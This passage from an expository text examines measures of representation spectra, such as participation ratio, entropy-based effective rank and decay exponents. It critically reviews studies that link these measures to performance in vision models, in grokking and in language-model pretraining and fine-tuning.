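| Two smallest set to zero | 1.62 | 1.95 | 2.24 |
| All multiplied by 10 | 1.66 | 2.10 | 3.98 |
| 100 directions of variance 0.2 added | 6.2 | 27 | 19.2 |

The entropy gives more weight to the tail than the participation ratio does. Both fall when the largest eigenvalue grows, even if no direction loses variance. The ridge count barely changes, because the direction with the largest eigenvalue already counted as almost a full parameter. The ridge count is the only one of the three that depends on the overall scale of the features, since it compares each eigenvalue with λ.

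The decay exponent α describes this example poorly. The spectrum falls like i^(−2) between the first and second eigenvalues and like i^(−6.2) between the fourth and fifth, so any fitted exponent would depend on the range of eigenvalues used. Real spectra are often closer to a power law, but their tails usually fall faster than the middle, so the choice of range still matters.

### Useful and useless variance

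The main objection to using these numbers as measures of quality is that they don't depend on the labels, so they can't measure how well the features align with the target. The last row of the table could equally describe a network that has learned a hundred weak but useful features or one whose hidden layer has picked up a hundred directions of irrelevant noise.

Another problem is that rescaling the features can change the participation ratio without changing the predictions. Dividing each of the five features by its standard deviation makes all the eigenvalues equal and raises the ratio from 1.66 to 5, but least squares with plenty of data still makes exactly the same predictions, because the weights adjust to compensate. With a ridge penalty, rescaling does change the predictions, and whether it improves them depends on which features determine the target.

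A label-free summary can therefore predict performance only if the compared models' features align about equally well with the target, or if alignment happens to rise and fall with the summary. Either condition could hold among networks trained on similar images with similar methods, and researchers first tested such summaries on networks of this kind.

### Choosing vision models without labels

Self-supervised vision models learn features from unlabelled images, for example by giving similar features to two distorted copies of the same picture. Researchers normally judge such a model by freezing it and training a linear classifier on its features, which requires labels. In 2022, Ghosh and colleagues proposed using the decay exponent instead. They reported that models with an exponent close to 1 did better on new tasks, across convolutional networks and transformers, supervised and self-supervised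 training, and object and scene recognition. These models were also less affected by wrong labels during fine-tuning. The same group published a follow-up later that year, with Agrawal as first author.

One inspiration was the mouse visual cortex, where the exponent is also about 1. Another was the theory of benign overfitting, in which an exponent of 1 is special when there are infinitely many features. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that this argument doesn't apply directly to finite networks.

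Garrido and colleagues proposed RankMe in 2023 for the same purpose. It is the entropy-based effective rank computed from the singular values of the feature matrix instead of the eigenvalues of its covariance. Taking square roots flattens the spectrum, so the five-eigenvalue example scores 3.47 instead of 2.10. A higher rank is supposed to indicate a better model.

*Efficient Coding of Natural Images using Maximum Manifold Capacity Representations*, by Yerxa, Kuang and colleagues (2023), contains figures that allow a small test of the exponent. They compared their method, MMCR, with five others, all using ResNet-50 and 100 passes through ImageNet. They measured the spectra on ImageNet validation images and the accuracy of a linear classifier on four data sets, including pictures of food, flowers and textures.

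| Method | Decay exponent | Participation ratio | ImageNet | Food | Flowers | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMCR | 1.04 | 279 | 72.1% | 73.6% | 91.4% | 70.0% |
| SwAV | 1.15 | 164 | 72.1% | 72.1% | 89.3% | 68.2% |
| Barlow Twins | 1.21 | 252 | 68.7% | 69.8% | 86.2% | 67.7% |
| SimCLR | 1.34 | 125 | 66.5% | 67.2% | 84.0% | 64.8% |
| BYOL | 1.35 | 248 | 69.3% | 70.6% | 84.8% | 67.6% |
| MoCo | 1.44 | 148 | 67.4% | 68.6% | 82.4% | 66.6% |

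Yerxa and colleagues conclude that exponents near 1 go with better performance. The general trend holds, as ranking the methods by exponent gives rank correlations with accuracy of 0.70 on ImageNet, 0.71 on food, 0.94 on flowers and 0.83 on textures. On food, however, BYOL beat Barlow Twins, one of the three methods with the lowest exponents, so their claim that those three were the top three on each of the new data sets isn't quite right.

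The participation ratio does about as well, with 0.70, 0.77, 0.77 and 0.83, so there is no particular reason in these figures to prefer the exponent. We also can't tell from them whether 1 is the best value, because every exponent in the table is above 1 and a rule of "the lower the better" fits equally well. That rule must fail at the extreme. Ghosh and colleagues note that the Barlow Twins objective, which penalises correlations between features, would drive the exponent to 0 if the penalty were strong enough. In any case, six models are too few to establish much.

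The benefit of a broad spectrum seems to vary with the task. In *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI*, Ergün, Chandarana and colleagues (2026) added a penalty that spreads a model's features over more directions. The entropy-based effective rank stayed higher throughout the network, but the improvement in detecting disease differed between tasks. The researchers conclude that transfer depends on how well the training objective matches the later task, which is again the alignment problem.

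### Spectral entropy and grokking

Comparisons between models can't separate the effect of the spectrum from the effects of their other differences. Grokking, the delayed rise in test accuracy discussed in the previous section, avoids this problem because it happens within a single network. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measured normalised spectral entropy throughout training. This entropy is the logarithm of the entropy-based effective rank divided by the logarithm of the number of features, so it lies between 0 and 1. It is 0.46 for the five-eigenvalue spectrum.

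The main task was addition modulo 97. A one-layer transformer with 128 features was trained on a fifth of all pairs of numbers, in ten runs from different random starts. It memorised the training pairs within about 500 steps but took 14,360 on average to reach 99% accuracy on the others. Over that period the entropy fell from about 0.78 to 0.61, equivalent to a drop in effective rank from 44 to 19. Subtraction and multiplication showed a similar pattern. For combining permutations of five objects, the transition came at a higher entropy, 0.655.

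The entropy at the moment of grokking averaged 0.609 over ten runs, ranging from 0.584 to 0.654. Truong and colleagues describe 0.609 as a critical threshold that the entropy crosses before every transition, but some runs generalised while still above it. The average warning of 1,020 steps comes from a different criterion, a fall of more than 0.05 within five successive measurements. On the permutation task, only five of the ten runs met that criterion before grokking.

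They also used the entropy to forecast when grokking would happen:

remaining steps ≈ 245,000 × (entropy − 0.609)^1.65

At an entropy of 0.70, the formula gives about 4,700 more steps before grokking. It explains 54% of the variation in the remaining time, with a 95% prediction interval of about 6,000 steps either way. Entropy was a far better predictor than the size of the weights, but the comparison left out the obvious alternative, the number of steps already taken. The reported average error of about 4% is for forecasts made just before grokking, when predicting that it was about to happen would have had almost no error.

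One experiment tested whether the fall in entropy causes grokking by changing the network's features during training. At every step, it replaced each example's feature vector with 90% of itself plus 10% of another example's. All ten runs still generalised, but they took about 19,400 steps on average instead of 14,360 (p = 0.044). A further 30 runs also forced the size of the weights to follow its original course, and 28 of them generalised, after an average of about 22,700 steps. This is good evidence that the size of the weights does not explain the delay.

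The mixing experiment is much weaker evidence for entropy. Mixing unrelated examples multiplies the whole covariance by 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which doesn't change the normalised entropy. The mixing can change the entropy only indirectly, by changing what the network learns, and corrupting every example's features might slow learning for many other reasons. Truong and colleagues list altered gradients as a possible confounder and don't claim a fully causal relationship.

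Low entropy isn't enough for a network to generalise. On addition modulo 41, a fully connected network memorised the training data and its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the supposed threshold. Its test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps, while a transformer on the same task generalised after about 1,600.

The two networks differed in which directions held most of the variance. A good solution to modular addition represents the answer with sines and cosines, and Truong and colleagues measured how strongly the leading eigenvectors correlated with such waves. In the transformers trained on the main task, the score rose from 0.12 to about 0.62 as the entropy fell. In the fully connected network, the highest correlation was about 0.05. Calculating this score requires the correct answer for every input.

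## Effective rank in language models, from 2024

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, its last layer produces a vector of d numbers, called the hidden activations. The model multiplies this vector by the unembedding matrix W, which has one row per vocabulary token, to get a score for each token. It then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

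Researchers have applied the entropy-based effective rank to both the covariance of the activations and the weight matrix W, and the shared name has caused some confusion. The covariance describes how features vary across inputs, as in the previous section. The effective rank of W is calculated from its singular values, without using any inputs. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, calculated both effective ranks for 108 small models and found little correlation between them.

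The model's predictions don't determine the effective rank of the activations or of W. Suppose d is 2, the two activations are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the two columns of W are perpendicular and equally long, so both effective ranks are 2. Multiplying the first activation by 10 and dividing the first column of W by 10 leaves every score unchanged but lowers the effective rank of the activations to 1.06 and that of W to 1.36.

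### The late decline of small models

Pythia is EleutherAI's family of open language models, with up to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI also released checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The smallest models, with up to 160 million parameters, get worse near the end of training, an effect known as saturation. Kulkarni and colleagues report that in 2024 Godey and colleagues, among others, linked saturation to the low effective rank of the unembedding matrix in the models that declined.

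The idea is plausible because the matrix W limits what a small model can express. A model with 64 activations and a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens can vary its token scores in only 64 independent ways, and in effectively fewer if a few singular values of W are much larger than the rest.

Kulkarni and colleagues tested this by training a 14-million-parameter model with the same configuration as Pythia-14M, but in the style of OLMo, an open model family from the research institute AI2. The only architectural difference was that each layer applied attention (which combines information from different positions) before its feed-forward step, while Pythia does both in parallel. Pythia-14M's loss rose at the end of training as the effective rank of W dropped sharply. Neither happened in the OLMo-style model. When they trained that model on less text and in smaller batches, W ended with a substantially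 lower effective rank, but the loss still didn't rise.

A low effective rank is therefore not enough to cause the decline. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that it isn't necessary either, but they don't show a model that declined while its rank stayed high. The rank fell gradually in the OLMo-style model, so a sudden drop might still do harm that a gradual one doesn't. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect parallel attention contributes to the decline. They also found that the largest singular value of W was much larger in Pythia-14M, which would by itself lower the effective rank.

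### Three phases of pretraining

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, studied activations in checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion. They ran each checkpoint on 15,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens and recorded the last layer's activations at the last token, which depend on all the text before it. They then computed the covariance of these activations across the texts, the decay exponent of its eigenvalues, and its RankMe (here the entropy-based effective rank of the eigenvalues).

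The training loss fell almost steadily, but the effective rank didn't. It went through three phases:

1. Collapse, which Li and colleagues call "warmup". While the learning rate is still being raised to its full value, the effective rank falls quickly. Models at this stage produce repetitive text that ignores the context.
2. Expansion, or "entropy-seeking". The effective rank grows two- to threefold and the decay exponent falls.
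3. Compression, or "compression-seeking". The effective rank falls again and the exponent rises, because variance becomes concentrated in the leading directions.

The same pattern appeared in other layers, on other data sets, and with different numbers and lengths of texts. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model showed signs of further expansion and compression late in training.

Li and colleagues studied what the Pythia models were learning in each phase by comparing the models' probabilities for the answers to TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, with those of a lookup model. The lookup model finds the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the training data and predicts whatever followed it there. In 72% of cases this stretch was at most four tokens long, so agreement with the lookup model mainly reflects memorised short phrases. Agreement rose during the expansion, peaked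 near its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, rose throughout the expansion and compression, while accuracy on TriviaQA rose suddenly, mostly during the compression.

Li and colleagues associate expansion with learning short phrases and compression with learning to use longer contexts. The timing is consistent with this, but TriviaQA also tests whether a model has stored the relevant fact, so the sudden rise in scores may not come from better use of context.

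Across the checkpoints of each model, SciQ accuracy correlated with RankMe at between −0.62 and −0.89. These figures probably overstate the connection because they aren't adjusted for the number of tokens seen. Accuracy mostly rises during training, so any quantity that mostly falls will correlate negatively with it. The sign also depends on the phase of training, since accuracy and effective rank both rise during the expansion phase. For vision models, by contrast, a higher RankMe was supposed to indicate a better model.

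### Large variance, little information

Li and colleagues also removed directions from the activations and measured SciQ accuracy again. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%.

| Model | All directions | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept | Top 10 removed | Top 50 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 22.5% | 31.8% | 84.9% | 83.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 20.2% | 32.7% | 89.3% | 90.6% |
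| OLMo-2-7B | 97.0% | 15.5% | 30.8% | 96.6% | 97.0% |

The models do no better than guessing when restricted to the ten directions of greatest variance, but they do about as well as before when only those ten are removed. The information needed for the answers must therefore lie mostly in the hundreds or thousands of directions with less variance.

Li and colleagues take this as a reason to use measures of the whole spectrum. But it is also a problem for RankMe, which falls when the largest eigenvalue grows and the others stay the same. If the leading directions matter as little as they do here, RankMe may fall without any change in what the model can do.

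### A toy model of the phases

The three phases also appear in a linear classifier that Li and colleagues trained with cross-entropy loss. The classifier computes features θx from an input x and class scores Wθx from those features. For the phases to appear, some classes must be much more common than others and there must be fewer features than classes, as is the case in language models.

The common classes separate first. The features then spread out as the classifier becomes more confident about them, which raises the effective rank. The rare classes separate last, when no direction is free, so the classifier encodes them mostly along the direction that is already largest, and the effective rank falls. The effective rank does not fall if all classes are equally common or there are enough features. With squared error instead of cross-entropy, it only rises and levels off.

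Li and colleagues prove that, for suitable starting weights, each singular value of the feature matrix changes at a rate proportional to its current size. They use this to explain why the dominant direction takes up new information, but proportional growth alone can't produce compression. If singular values of 2 and 1 both double, their ratio stays the same and so does the effective rank. For compression, the larger value has to grow by a greater percentage. That depends on how the remaining errors line up with each direction, which the theorem doesn't determine. The proof also assumes that learning one example has no effect on the predictions for any other.

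### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers usually train a language model further after pretraining to make it useful as an assistant. Li and colleagues measured RankMe across three stages of this further training for Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model that AI2 built from Llama 3.1. RankMe rose during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and again during direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers where one is preferred. It fell during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model earns a reward for answers that a program confirms are correct.

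After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on problems from a mathematics competition, the model solved more problems than before when given 16 attempts at each, but fewer when given 256. Reinforcement learning seems to have made good answers more frequent and the range of answers narrower. The narrower range is consistent with a lower effective rank, but a single sequence of training stages can't show that one caused the other.

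In another experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned successive checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on one set of conversations. Starting from a later checkpoint improved predictions on held-out conversations from the same set but not on conversations from a different set. The later checkpoints had a higher RankMe, and they suggest that the extra capacity encourages overfitting to the fine-tuning data. But the later checkpoints also had more pretraining, which could equally be the cause. The higher RankMe is also surprising late in training, unless this model had entered another expansion.

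### Effective rank and training settings

Kulkarni and colleagues compared finished models instead of following a few through training. Their 108 OLMo-style models had 4 to 75 million parameters, not counting those for token embeddings, and they trained them on 8 to 128 billion tokens of the Pile, the text collection used for Pythia. For each of six sizes they varied the batch size, the weight decay, the peak learning rate, the final learning rate and the number of tokens. The effects on the unembedding matrix and on the loss often differed:

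| Change in training | Effective rank of W | Loss on similar text |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Rises | Falls, then rises |
| Stronger weight decay | Rises | Rises for the smallest models, can fall for larger ones |
| Higher peak learning rate | Changes little | Depends on model size |
| Final learning rate at 10% of the peak, not 0 or 1% | Rises | Rises |
| More tokens, in larger batches | Rises | Falls |

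The last row doesn't isolate the effect of more text, because Kulkarni and colleagues increased the batch size along with the number of tokens to limit the number of training steps. Larger batches raise the effective rank by themselves.

The best models usually had a high effective rank, but there were many exceptions. Effective rank ranged from 40% to 80% of the maximum among 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, and from 10% to 80% among 4-million-parameter models with a loss near 6.5.

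The next table gives rank correlations with the loss, so a negative number means that a higher effective rank goes with a better model.

| Adjusted for | Unembedding matrix | Last-token activations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.70 | 0.77 |
| Model size and tokens, by linear regression | −0.21 | −0.01 |
| Model size and tokens, by a scaling law | −0.72 | 0.73 |
| All training settings | −0.13 | −0.12 |

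The second and third rows adjust for the same two quantities but show completely different results. The third row is very close to the unadjusted row, probably because the fitted scaling law (a formula for loss in terms of model size and data) did not remove most of the effect of size.

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. The training settings account for most of the differences between these models, so holding them fixed leaves little variation. If small batches harmed a model by lowering the effective rank of W, adjusting for batch size would also hide that harm. A separate test avoids this problem by measuring how much the effective rank improves a prediction of loss based on model size, compute and tokens. For both matrices, the improvement was less than 1% of the variance in loss.

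Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that effective rank mainly reflects training choices and can't reliably predict performance. Their most direct evidence is that some settings, such as very large batches or a high final learning rate, raise both the effective rank and the loss. Effective rank also poorly predicted how well the models learned from fine-tuning on Python code.

Effective rank was more informative about quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Some 4-million-parameter models trained with little weight decay predicted text well even though W had a very low effective rank, but they became much worse after quantisation.

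### Where the two studies disagree

Li and colleagues found that memorisation increased while the effective rank was rising, and that the ability to answer factual questions improved mostly while it was falling. Kulkarni and colleagues reverse this when they say that Li and colleagues linked low effective rank to memorising phrases and high effective rank to generalisation.

Most of the findings are compatible. Every training run could go through an expansion and a compression, with batch size and weight decay affecting the final effective rank. Kulkarni and colleagues looked mainly at W and mostly at finished models, so their experiments don't test the three phases. Their comparison with Pythia-14M contradicts the 2024 explanation of saturation, but Li and colleagues don't rely on that explanation.

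The two studies disagree mainly about how effective rank should be used. Li and colleagues suggest that it could help developers choose a checkpoint for fine-tuning, whereas Kulkarni and colleagues advise against stopping training because the effective rank is falling. The evidence favours Kulkarni and colleagues. In both studies, a higher effective rank of the activations was associated with worse performance, but in Kulkarni and colleagues' 108 models the relationship vanished after a linear adjustment for size and tokens. Li and colleagues made no comparable adjustment. But the evidence is limited because Kulkarni and colleagues' models are at least ten times smaller than most of those Li and colleagues studied, and the effective rank of their activations varied little.

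### Starting from logic or from language

Kulkarni and colleagues recommend comparing effective ranks only between models with matched training settings. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, did this with four 254-million-parameter models. All four trained on the same 100 billion tokens of English text, but three first trained on about 2.5 billion tokens of symbolic data. The three kinds of symbolic data were algorithmic tasks such as sorting, formal languages built from nested brackets, and step-by-step logical derivations.

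| First trained on | Perplexity (lower is better) | Mean accuracy on 17 language tasks | Relative fall in accuracy after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.18 | 77.3% | 24.7% |
| Algorithmic tasks | 11.09 | 76.8% | 31.6% |
| Formal languages | 11.07 | 80.3% | 22.0% |
| Logical derivations | 11.07 | 87.4% | 14.4% |

(Pruning here means setting the 40% of weights judged least important to zero.)

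RankMe rose and then fell in these models, as Li and colleagues had found in larger ones. The model that started with logic had the lowest RankMe during the compression, the best accuracy and the greatest resistance to pruning. Cheng and colleagues attribute the resistance to the model's more compact representation. That may be right, but the derivations could have improved accuracy and lowered the effective rank separately. Each row also comes from a single training run. The accuracy comparison somewhat favours the models trained on symbolic data, because Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one of those three reached 80%.

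A lower effective rank doesn't always go with better performance, even between models with the same architecture and data. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-0.6B to forecast time series, starting from either its pretrained weights or random ones. They computed the covariance of the activations over nearly all positions in 10,000 series and averaged its effective rank over the 28 layers.

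With random weights, the effective rank fell from about 440 to about 10 within 500 steps. With pretrained weights, it started at about 50 and declined gradually to about 27. The pretrained model learned faster and forecast better, although its effective rank was higher after the first few hundred steps. Roger and colleagues interpret the fall from 440 as the collapse phase described by Li and colleagues, which the pretrained model could skip because it had already collapsed during pretraining.

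The average also obscured that the pretrained model's effective rank rose in the middle layers and fell in the early and late ones. On ordinary text, the effective rank dropped from about 165 to about 25 as the model lost its ability to predict language. A fall in effective rank on one kind of input can therefore accompany either better performance on that input or the loss of a skill.

### Covariance within one prompt

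*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) computes a covariance between the token positions of a single prompt, whereas the studies above compute one between features. For a prompt of T tokens with D activations each, H is the T × D matrix of activations at one layer, with the average over positions subtracted. The token covariance map is the T × T matrix HHᵀ/D, and its entry for two positions measures how similar their activations are.

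This is a kernel matrix with tokens in place of training examples, so its spectrum contains no information beyond the spectrum of the features' covariance over the same positions. But the map shows which parts of the prompt resemble each other, such as the question and one of the answer options.

Eliasof applied the maps to 14 open models with up to about 7 billion parameters, on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. In 99.97% of 19,880 model-prompt pairs, the effective rank was lowest at an intermediate layer. This dip was absent in an untrained Pythia model and developed during training. In Qwen2.5-7B, the dip came about a tenth of the way through the layers, while answers read out from intermediate layers were most accurate about three quarters of the way through.

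Eliasof proposes that a model first compresses the prompt and then compares the options. Some evidence for the comparison stage is causal. Replacing one answer option's activations near the dip with another's made the model prefer the new option in about 10% of cases. The evidence that the low-rank structure itself matters is weaker. Keeping only the leading quarter of the directions at that point lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points, but random disturbances of the same size often lowered it as much.

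The maps had mixed success as predictors of performance. Eliasof predicted each model's average accuracy from the other 13 models. Adding covariance measures to model size raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy from 0.81 to 0.94, but size alone predicted the actual accuracies more closely. In a separate test, four measures of the hidden activations' effective rank explained 80% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 68% for four measures of the maps. Neither test is strong with only 14 models from four families. The measures didn't consistently predict whether a model would answer an individual question correctly.
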